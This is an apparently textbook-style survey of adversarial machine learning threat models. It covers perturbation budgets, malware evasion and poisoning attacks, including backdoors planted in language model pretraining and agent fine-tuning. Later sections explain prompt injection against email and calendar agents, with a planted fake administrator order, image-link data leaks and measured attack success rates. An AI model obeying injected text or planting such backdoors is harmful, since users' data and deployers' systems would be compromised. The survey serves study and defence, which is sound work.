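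Attackers may also be limited to one class of data. Outsiders can usually create only malicious examples, while an insider might alter harmless ones too. Huang and colleagues thought people filtering their own mail were unlikely to mislabel it on purpose, so an attacker would have to trick them. It seemed feasible to trick someone into marking a scrambled legitimate message as spam, but not into marking spam as legitimate, so the researchers studied attacks that block real mail. The same filter would need a different threat model on a public webmail service, where some users are spammers.

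### Measuring a change to an input

For a single input at deployment, researchers usually express the constraint as a budget. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the input's features. The three common ways to measure its size are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any one feature. Some papers also use $\ell_0$, the number of features changed. The attacker may use any change $\delta$ whose norm is at most a budget $\epsilon$. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls a model locally robust at an input if no change within the budget alters the model's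 answer.

A linear classifier with two features shows how the choice of norm matters. Suppose its weights are 3 and −4, and it blocks any file that scores above 0. The attacker's file scores 2, so the attacker has to lower its score to 0.

| Norm | Cheapest change | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Raise the second feature by 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Lower the first by 0.24 and raise the second by 0.32 | 0.4 |
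| $\ell_\infty$ | Lower the first and raise the second by about 0.29 each | 0.29 |

Under $\ell_1$, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget on any feature, so the attacker uses it all on the feature with the largest weight. Under $\ell_\infty$, changing a second feature by the same amount uses no more of the budget, so the attacker changes both. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the general rule that the budget needed is the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights. The dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$ and vice versa, while $\ell_2$ is its own dual. The budgets are therefore 2/4 for $\ell_1$, 2/5 for $\ell_2$ and 2/7 for $\ell_\infty$.

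Now suppose the attacker cannot change the second feature, perhaps because a mail server sets it. The attacker must then lower the first by 2/3, or about 0.67, which is the budget under all three norms. That more than doubles the $\ell_\infty$ budget but raises the $\ell_1$ budget by only a third. If the first feature were fixed instead, the $\ell_1$ budget would stay the same, because the $\ell_1$ attack changes only the second feature.

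Budgets in different norms are not comparable, so the 0.29 in the table does not describe a weaker attacker than the 0.5. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a defence claimed to withstand $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5. Beating it with $\ell_\infty$ changes of less than 0.1 is informative but does not refute the claim. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 5.5, well above the 1.5 limit.

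The number of features also explains why tiny changes can have large effects. On a linear model, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, a fact that *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses in one of its proofs. With two features and the weights above, a budget of 0.01 can shift the score by 0.07. With 1,000 features whose weights are all 1 or −1, the same budget can shift it by 10.

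For a deep network, the division is only approximate, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Finding the exact answer is NP-complete, so testers generally run the best attacks they have. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, notes that these attacks give an upper bound on accuracy under attack, since a better attack might succeed where they failed. A certified defence supplies a proof for each input it covers, but only for changes within the stated norm and budget.

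### Would a real attacker keep to the budget?

Setting a norm budget doesn't explain why an attacker would have to stay within it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for reasons in real systems and described five situations.

| Situation | Does the attacker start from a given input? | What limits the attacker | Example |
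|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Yes | Nobody must be able to tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Yes | The content must survive, however obvious the change | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | No | The input must seem ordinary to a person | A banned visitor's disguise, with guards watching |
| Content-constrained input | No | The input must carry a certain payload | Spam or malware |
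| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated stream of a boxing match want the attacker to succeed. They will put up with cropping, a thick border or a recording of someone's television, as long as they can follow the fight. In practice, pirates use such tricks to get past copyright filters.

Most research on defences assumed a much narrower setting, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm bound. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty such papers. This setting is closest to the first row of the table, for which they found no convincing example. An attacker might prefer a subtle change, but would rarely give up if only an obvious one worked.

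They also objected that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but usually counts as a large change, while two images at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original can look completely different. Their best-known example concerns the stop sign that many papers use as motivation. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny changes but is less accurate on ordinary signs may not be an improvement.

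Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written the critique, replied the following year. They agreed that norm budgets don't match real threats very well. But they argued that a precise rule lets others test a claim, and that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. They also gave reasons for the research other than security. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. *RobustBench* likewise calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement, and add that nobody can write a formula for "means the same to a person".

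Robustness within a norm budget is necessary only if the real attacker can make the small changes that the budget allows. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign or has to produce a working program cannot make such changes freely. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a norm budget makes the attacker too strong in this respect. A malware detector could fail a norm-based test and still stop the malware that people can write. The replies are therefore convincing for uploaded images but much less so elsewhere.

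Anyone can check whether an attack stays within a norm budget, but such budgets are of little help with language models, since a person who types a jailbreak can usually write anything and has no original text to stay close to. *Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", describes small image perturbations as a "toy" problem on which progress has still been slow. It argues that the newer problems are harder both to define and to solve.

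### Malware has to keep working

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what a content-constrained attacker must do. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that turns an Android app into a list of ones and zeros recording which permissions, web addresses and other components the app contains. An attacker can easily find a list that DREBIN accepts, but then needs a real app with those features, and no formula turns a list back into a program.

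They identify four kinds of constraint on the real object:

- **Available transformations** are the edits the attacker can make automatically. Adding code is safer than removing it, because removal might break the malware.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the program must still do its job, which the attacker can check with a set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
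- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change must survive ordinary clean-up, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Satisfying these constraints often changes features the attacker didn't want to touch, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, adding a harmless-looking function may require importing other code, which has features of its own. In the linear example, suppose that raising the second feature always raises the first by 0.2. That adds 0.6 to the score, so the attacker has to raise the second feature by 0.65 instead of 0.5. An attacker usually can't predict these side effects exactly, because they depend on the program that receives the new code.

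They prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its feature list exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, which may be why so much early research on images could ignore the distinction between the two kinds of attack.

For their own attack, they cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malware. They put each piece behind a condition that was always false, so it never ran, and wrote the condition so that static analysis tools would have difficulty detecting this. No single transplant could add more than one new permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous. The attacker knew everything about the detector.

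The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Every malicious app that the researchers managed to modify got past both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Producing each app took a few minutes on average. The 100% success rate leaves out apps that crashed the researchers' code analysis software, and they checked that the modified apps would install and start but could not test every function. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on a limit to the number of changed features, because the attacker lost little by adding the extra features needed to get past the hardened detector.

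### Poisoning with correct labels

An attacker who poisons labelled training data may also have no control over the labels, because someone else assigns them. The image backdoor of 2017 depended on changing the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the examples, and each one carries the label an honest person would give it. Malware authors who upload samples to public collections and buyers of expired web domains face this limit, because other people write the labels or captions.

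Attackers can do harm even when restricted to clean labels, as the attacks on SpamBayes showed with messages correctly labelled as spam. This restriction hardly matters in the pre-training of a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, so whoever writes the text also supplies the right answers. The restriction matters again in fine-tuning if the developer's own staff write or check the answers.

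### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Researchers traditionally stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which makes poisoning large language models look difficult. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents for larger models. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents,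 inserted at random points, and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by 50 after the trigger.

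The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The effect stayed about the same across sizes even though the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning when Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples as the clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A larger training set therefore helps attackers, because it gives them more places to put the same 250 documents. If Graf and colleagues are right that a planted web comment has roughly a 4% chance of surviving a developer's processing, an attacker would need to post about 6,000 comments to get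 250 through, assuming that very long comments survive as often as short ones.

The pre-training result concerns an unusually simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, which requires no skill. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not show that it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened when training continued on clean text. The researchers left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

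In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was designed to make the agents download and run a script from the attacker's website. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in some folder names, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%.

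When the researchers cut the poison for the rare string to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, but theirs were much longer, so the total number of tokens was similar. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with more poison (0.01%) produced the command slightly less often (0.8%), so neither figure is precise. The content of the documents mattered as much as their number. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead of ordinary prose stating the rule as a fact, the rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

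Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, with success on the folder names rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company, because fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. The results probably differ because clean fine-tuning data can correct a general preference but almost never contains a secret trigger. The preference also had no obvious threshold. In the smallest model, before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens increased the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points, respectively.

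The number of poisoned documents is also a useful measure for some fine-tuning attacks on agents. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved without the trigger and was easy to catch.

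Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

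They suggest that the poison alone doesn't establish whether German goes with the number task or with the name, and that a model trained only on the poison tends to link German to the task. Ordinary lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but a developer who tested the suspicious files in isolation would conclude that they were harmless, and reading them wouldn't reveal the problem either.

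The better unit therefore depends on the attacker's goal and on how the model learns. The number of poisoned examples is usually the better guide for a hidden backdoor in a language model, while their share of the training data makes more sense for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the share to study how much worse a model predicts clean text, and finds that sensitivity to the poison also depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. SpamBayes calculates its scores from the proportion of messages that contain a word, so an attacker who faces an inbox ten times as large needs about ten times as many attack messages.

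Both kinds of limit assume that the attacker is an outsider. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that studies usually poison 5% or less of the training data because the attacker must not alert whoever builds the model. If the builder is the attacker, all of the training data could be poisoned, and a defence that works at 5% may fail completely.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

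In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, the share of devices the attacker controls is equivalent to the poison budget. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier studies of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy had assumed a share between 20% and 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean controlling about 250 million phones.

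They argue for much lower limits, which depend on what the attacker can change. An attacker who only alters the data on a device doesn't need to break into its software, and might reach 0.1% of devices. Sending a made-up model update requires control of the device itself, so they put that limit at 0.01%. For Gboard, that would still be 100,000 phones, which at their price of about $25 each would cost $2.5 million before paying anyone to run them. A team able to do this could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware.

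Controlling the device takes more effort than altering its data, but it gives the attacker more power. Altered data can only produce updates that the training calculation could produce from some data. For example, if part of the model takes the larger of two numbers, the gradient of that step is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who controls the device can write the update directly and replace that gradient with any number.

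The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averages all the updates, for three standard datasets.

| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of devices | Altered updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

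Shejwalkar and colleagues describe this as highly robust, and it is robust compared with earlier claims that a single malicious device could prevent training from working. But one malicious device in ten thousand lowered the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten percentage points, and they argue in the same paper that a loss of a few points would matter to a company and could go unnoticed for a long time.

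Their case is stronger when the server has a simple defence. Norm bounding, for example, shrinks any update $\nabla$ longer than a limit $\tau$ by multiplying it by $\tau / \lVert\nabla\rVert$. With defences of this kind, attackers who controlled 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most tests. Capping how much data each device contributes also worked well against altered data. The study left out backdoors, so these results don't settle the question for them.

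### Security evaluation curves

Any single budget is partly a guess about the attacker, so it is safer to test many and plot the results as security evaluation curves, as Biggio and Roli recommend. Huang and colleagues drew one for SpamBayes, varying the attacker's share of the training set from 0 to 10%, and one for the Abilene detector, varying the added traffic up to 50%. For the gradual version of the Abilene attack, the horizontal axis was the number of weeks.

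The made-up numbers below illustrate Biggio and Roli's example of two classifiers whose ranking reverses as the $\ell_\infty$ budget grows (measured in steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale).

| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 84% | 45% | 6% |
| Classifier B | 88% | 80% | 66% | 35% |

A does better than B when tested at 2 but worse when tested at 4. Both results are correct, but the owner couldn't tell from either one alone that the ranking reverses in between.

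Carlini and colleagues give two common ways to reduce robustness to one number:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x':\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big]$$

The left-hand expression fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and averages the worst loss the attacker can cause within it, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the original and altered inputs. The right-hand expression averages the distance to the nearest successful attack, where $A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as successes. An error-rate curve contains both kinds of information. If the attacks are as good as possible, the error rate at a given budget is the share of inputs with a successful attack within that distance. The median distance is the budget at which attacks succeed on half the inputs, which is just under 4 for A and between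 4 and 8 for B.

The curve of accuracy against attack budget can also reveal a bad test. An attacker with a larger budget can always make the smaller change, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. If it does, the attack is probably getting stuck, an error that Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. Accuracy should also eventually fall to the level of guessing, because an attacker who can move every pixel by half its range can turn any picture into the same plain grey. If accuracy is still above guessing at that budget, the test is missing attacks that would work.

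Poisoning curves need more care, because an attack may work better with fewer poisoned examples. With 30,000 training examples in total, Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor worked best when 30% were poisoned, succeeding 58.7% of the time. It did not work at all when every example was poisoned, so a tester who tried only the largest amount would have seen no effect. The budget should therefore be an upper limit, and the attacker should be free to use any smaller amount.

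The range of attacker budgets tested matters too, and so does the unit used to measure them. Federated learning studies that began with attackers controlling 20% of devices provided almost no evidence about attackers controlling 0.1%. If Souly and colleagues' results were plotted against the share of poisoned data, each model size would have a separate curve, and larger models would seem to take a smaller share to poison. When the results are plotted against the number of poisoned documents, the curves nearly coincide.

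## Where the attacker gets in: sensors, suppliers, prompts and tools

What an attacker can change depends on which part of a system they can reach. Someone with a few stickers can alter a road sign but not the image file that a car's software makes from it, while someone who has broken into the car's computer can alter the file without going near the sign. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into it or read something out of it.

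### From the road sign to the brakes

Papernot and colleagues map the attack surface by following data through a deployed system. A sensor records a physical object, software turns the recording into the model's input, the model computes an output, and a machine or a person acts on it. The table shows these steps for a car that recognises road signs.

| Stage | In the car | What an attacker there can do |
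|---|---|---|
| Physical object | The sign | Put stickers on it, cover it or replace it |
| Sensor | The camera | Block the lens or shine a light into it |
| Digital input | The pixels | Set any pixel to any value |
| Model | The classifier | Read or change the parameters |
| Output | "Stop", with a score | Replace the label or lower the score |
| Action | Braking | Send a different command to the brakes |

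Attacks on the last two stages need no knowledge of machine learning. For example, an attacker who can send commands to the brakes does not need to fool the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

The attacker's optimisation problem changes with the point of entry. Let $o$ be the object, $s$ the sensor and $p$ the software that prepares the image, so that the model receives $p(s(o))$. An attacker who can edit the image file chooses the altered input $x'$ directly. An attacker at the roadside has to solve

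$$\max_{o' \in \Phi_{\text{object}}} \mathcal{A}\big(p(s(o'))\big)$$

where $\Phi_{\text{object}}$ is the set of changes they can make to the sign. The camera also sees the sign from many distances and in different light, so $s$ keeps changing and the altered sign has to work for most of its versions.

Papernot and colleagues treat access "through pipeline only" as separate from the attacker's knowledge. Attacks through the pipeline can still succeed. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples on paper and photographed them, and an object recognition model misclassified the photographs. Blurring and changes in contrast did not stop the attack. Sharif and colleagues printed an adversarial pattern on glasses frames, and a face recognition model misidentified the wearer.

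The later stages affect what counts as a successful attack. If an intrusion detector raises an alarm only above a certain confidence, the attacker only has to push the score below that threshold, even if "attack" remains the most likely label. Wrongly detecting a "stop" sign on a motorway is an ordinary classification error, but it blocks the road if it makes a car halt in the fast lane.

Training data pass through a pipeline too. The tool Polygraph generated signatures of computer worms from network traffic. Perdisci and colleagues couldn't edit Polygraph's prepared training data, so they added noise to the worm's traffic. Polygraph split that traffic into pieces and built signatures from the noise, so the signatures didn't identify the worm.

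### NIST's lists of capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues describe points of entry as capabilities. They list six for predictive systems, such as classifiers, and four for generative ones.

| Capability | Predictive | Generative | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Yes | Yes | Inserting or modifying training examples |
| Model control | Yes | Yes | Changing the parameters |
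| Query access | Yes | Yes | Sending inputs and reading the outputs |
| Test data control | Yes | No | Altering the deployed model's inputs |
| Label limit | Yes | No | Poisoning examples without choosing their labels |
| Source code control | Yes | No | Changing the training code or a library it uses |
| Resource control | No | Yes | Altering documents or web pages that the model will read |

Being unable to change labels restricts the attacker. Some attackers can instead change labels but not the examples themselves, which gives them rather little power. Papernot and colleagues describe work by Biggio and colleagues on two-class support vector machines, classifiers that look for the widest gap between classes. To degrade them, the attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels at random, or about 30% when choosing the examples classified with the most confidence. Attackers who could write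 the contents of messages seriously damaged SpamBayes with 1% of its training data, although the comparison is rough because the classifiers differ.

The list for generative systems is shorter, but these systems don't have fewer points of entry. Vassilev and colleagues still discuss tampering with code under supply chain attacks. The main change is how they treat inputs at deployment. Someone who types a prompt has query access, while someone who writes a web page that the application will fetch has resource control.

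The predictive list makes no such distinction. Test data control covers both the malware author who submits a file to a scanner and the stranger who puts stickers on a stop sign, though the stranger never uses the car that reads the sign. Like the author of a malicious web page, the stranger attacks a system that somebody else is operating.

### An agent that reads email

A language model agent can be followed through in the same way as the car. Consider an agent that reads its user's email and calendar and can send messages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the loop that such an agent runs:

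1. The agent receives the developer's system prompt and the user's request.
2. It may look up relevant documents in a database.
3. The model may write out a plan.
4. The model generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to give it.
5. The surrounding software runs the tool.
6. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop continues from step 2.

Different people can reach different parts of this loop.

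| Part of the agent | Who can normally put something into it |
|---|---|
| Model parameters | The model's developer and anyone who can poison its training data |
| System prompt | The company that built the agent |
| User's request | The user |
| Emails and calendar entries | Anyone who can send the user a message or an invitation |
| Tools and their descriptions | The tools' suppliers |
| Tool calls | Anyone who has managed to steer the model |

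In the car, data flow mostly in one direction, from the sign to the brakes. The agent's actions produce new inputs, so an attacker who controls one step can influence all the later ones. (Stored memory can carry that influence into later sessions.)

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes an attack in which a user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event. The agent looks up the event, and the calendar entry contains text written to look like an urgent order from an administrator to email a certain address. The agent's model, a small one called Qwen3-4B, abandons the user's question and sends the email. Nobody had broken into the calendar or the email account, and both tools worked as intended.

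### One channel for instructions and data

Before a language model processes a conversation, software joins all the messages into one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the system prompt, the user's request and each tool result begin and end. Hofer and colleagues point out that these markers are the only separation. Inside the model, the text of an email goes through the same calculations as the user's request. They write the full input as

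$$x = C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})$$

where $x_{\text{fixed}}$ contains the system prompt, the request and the tool definitions, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, and $C$ places that text inside something like an email. The attacker looks for the $x_{\text{adv}}$ that makes the desired output most likely.

Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the box for a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models have no reliable equivalent defense. Developers train models to give priority to the system prompt, which makes injected instructions less likely to work but doesn't rule them out.

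Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document, for instance when they ask it to set up a program as its manual describes. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that most benchmarks leave them out. A defence that discards everything resembling an instruction can therefore score well on a benchmark and be useless for much real work. The researchers tested eight defences, and none combined strong protection, usefulness and speed.

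In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "direct prompt injection" for cases in which the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the model will process while handling another user's request, so the user is usually a victim.

An indirect attacker can hide the instruction in a part of a page that people don't see, or encode it and ask the model to decode it. A short injection can also send the model to another page that contains the rest. The instruction might tell an email agent to forward certain messages, or to send a copy of the malicious email to everyone in the address book, which would make the email a worm. Even an assistant with no tool for sending messages can leak data if its chat window displays images. The attacker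 gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains the private data. When the window tries to load the image, it sends the data to that server.

Because no defence stops every injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that some will succeed. One approach uses several models with different permissions, so that the model that reads strangers' emails can't send messages.

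### Does position need an axis of its own?

An attacker's position is their relationship to the system. The attacker may be a user, a third party who writes content that the system reads, a supplier of one of its parts, or an insider who works on it. Position isn't one of NIST's five dimensions, although the capabilities dimension partly covers it.

The attacker's point of entry is worth treating as a separate axis because the same instruction calls for different defences depending on who plants it. An example is an instruction telling a company's email agent to forward all its invoices to an outside address.

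| Position | How the instruction gets in | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| User | They type it | Limit what each user's agent can read, or close the account |
| Third party | They hide it in an email | Ask the user to approve messages to new addresses |
| Supplier | They build it into a tool or train it into the model | Check where components come from and restrict what each one receives |
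| Insider | They add it to the system prompt | Have a second person review every change |

Closing an account doesn't stop an outsider who never had one. Asking the user for approval doesn't help when the user is the attacker, and it may not help against a malicious email tool, because the tool can copy a message after the user approves it.

An attacker's position often implies certain capabilities, such as query access for users and resource control for third parties, but not always. If a user copies a paragraph from a web page into a chat, an instruction hidden in it arrives through the user's own prompt, though its author is a third party with no access to the system. A web author, a paid annotator and an employee may all have training data control, but the company has a contract with only the last two. It therefore seems worth stating both what the attacker can change and who they are.

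Models from suppliers are especially hard to check. Companies can audit open-source code for hidden functions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that they may not be able to audit a model's parameters in the same way. Buyers also often compress a model by storing its parameters with less precision. Researchers have built a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when compressed this way, so a buyer who tests only the original file would miss the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues have described backdoors that are undetectable in theory. If these prove practical, inspecting the finished model won't be enough, and companies will depend more on preventing insiders and suppliers from planting backdoors.

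### "Supply chain" means different things

Authors who do record the attacker's position don't all use the same categories. Suppose someone plants a false document in the database that a company's AI agent searches. Wang and colleagues count this as a supply-chain attack, because they group the database with the training data as partially trusted. Villa and colleagues class the attacker as a third party, since their supply-chain attackers are people who poison training data. Chu assigns the attack to the "environment" and uses "supply chain" for compromised models, tools and software packages. NIST's taxonomy classifies it as indirect prompt injection through resource control.

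A report that "supply-chain attacks" have increased could refer to poisoned documents, poisoned training sets or malicious tools, and different teams are usually responsible for each.

### Three ways to describe an agent's attacker

Chu describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An attacker may be an outsider, a semi-trusted principal (such as a malicious user) or someone in the supply chain. Persistence refers to whether the attack is a single interaction or a sustained campaign.

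A longer list divides the people and systems around an agent into six classes: developer, operator, user, peer agent, supplier and environment. The operator is the company that deploys the agent, and a peer agent is another agent that works with the first. Chu argues that a defence is unsound if it assumes all six are honest. Insiders have no class of their own, so a dishonest employee would have to count as a developer or an operator.

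Agents are supposed to obey the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment. In practice, they often treat text from the environment as though it came from someone with authority. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and attributes indirect prompt injection to it. This also explains why attackers so often write injections in the style of system alerts.

The scheme is less reliable for classifying techniques than for classifying attackers, because a technique's position depends on how it is delivered. Chu places Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to find effective strings of tokens, under "external". But GCG is best known as a jailbreak that users type themselves, which would make the attacker a semi-trusted principal. Hofer and colleagues used it for text planted in emails and documents.

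Hofer and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge along two independent axes: access to the model, which may be white-box or black-box, and knowledge of the particular case. A single-task attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what is in the files, while a task-universal attacker has to write one injection for many possible requests. Both know how the agent works, including its prompt templates and tools, so Vassilev and colleagues would probably call the "black-box" attacker grey-box.

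The researchers tested these attackers in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services. They combined five user requests with four malicious goals in each of four settings (office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack), giving 80 pairs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious action. The white-box attacker used GCG. The black-box attacker used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which another language model writes injections and improves the most promising ones based on the agent's responses.

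| Attack and target | Attacker knows the task | Attacker doesn't know the task |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP on Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP on GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GCG prepared on open models, used on GPT-5 | Below 1% | Below 1% |

Knowing the user's task made almost no difference to the attacker's average success rate, so keeping users' requests private may offer little protection. Generic claims of authority worked on Qwen3-4B regardless of the task. They mostly failed on GPT-5, where injections had to fit the user's request. The universal attack on GPT-5 succeeded on none of the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of its training examples. In the other settings, it worked in more cases than the single-task attack. At least one of its four independently prepared injections worked on 30% of all pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task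 attack.

GCG seems to have made poor use of the parameters. When the researchers replaced its gradient with random choices, it did about as well or slightly better. In two of the settings, it scored roughly 33% with random choices and 25% with the gradient.

The attacker's own model mattered more. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, the universal attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. The usual axes don't cover the quality of the attacker's tools, so a test with an older attacking model may understate the risk even if nothing else in the threat model has changed.

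TAP also needs more than the ability to send an email, because it uses the agent's full response and tool calls to improve each injection. A stranger wouldn't normally see these in the victim's account, so a real attacker would have to build a copy of the agent and practise on that. This is feasible when the agent runs on a model that anyone can buy access to, but much harder if its design is secret.

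Villa and colleagues take a more abstract approach, based on the security games that cryptographers use. They reduce a system to two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model, and INFER turns a prompt, its context and the model into a result. The set ATK lists what the attacker can do, such as inject data into LEARN, inject data into INFER or see the model. The attacker wins by producing a result that violates $\phi$, a condition that defines what is helpful and harmless.

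This makes it possible to prove that a system built from secure parts is itself secure. However, these games have no grey-box attackers, which is a serious gap when the system is an agent. Someone attacking an email agent may know its system prompt and tools but not the model's parameters. The games only let an attacker either see the model or have black-box access, so they can't represent this partial knowledge, although it could determine whether the attack works. Villa and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can implement $\phi$ as a program. Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by checking for specific actions, such as whether an email was sent. Actions are easier to measure, but the checks cover only the harms the tester thought of.

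### What prompt injection attacks are for

Wang and colleagues classified 37 papers on prompt injection attacks published up to October 2025 and counted 30 on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. Villa and colleagues' table of attacks, by contrast, lists confidentiality as the only goal of prompt injection.

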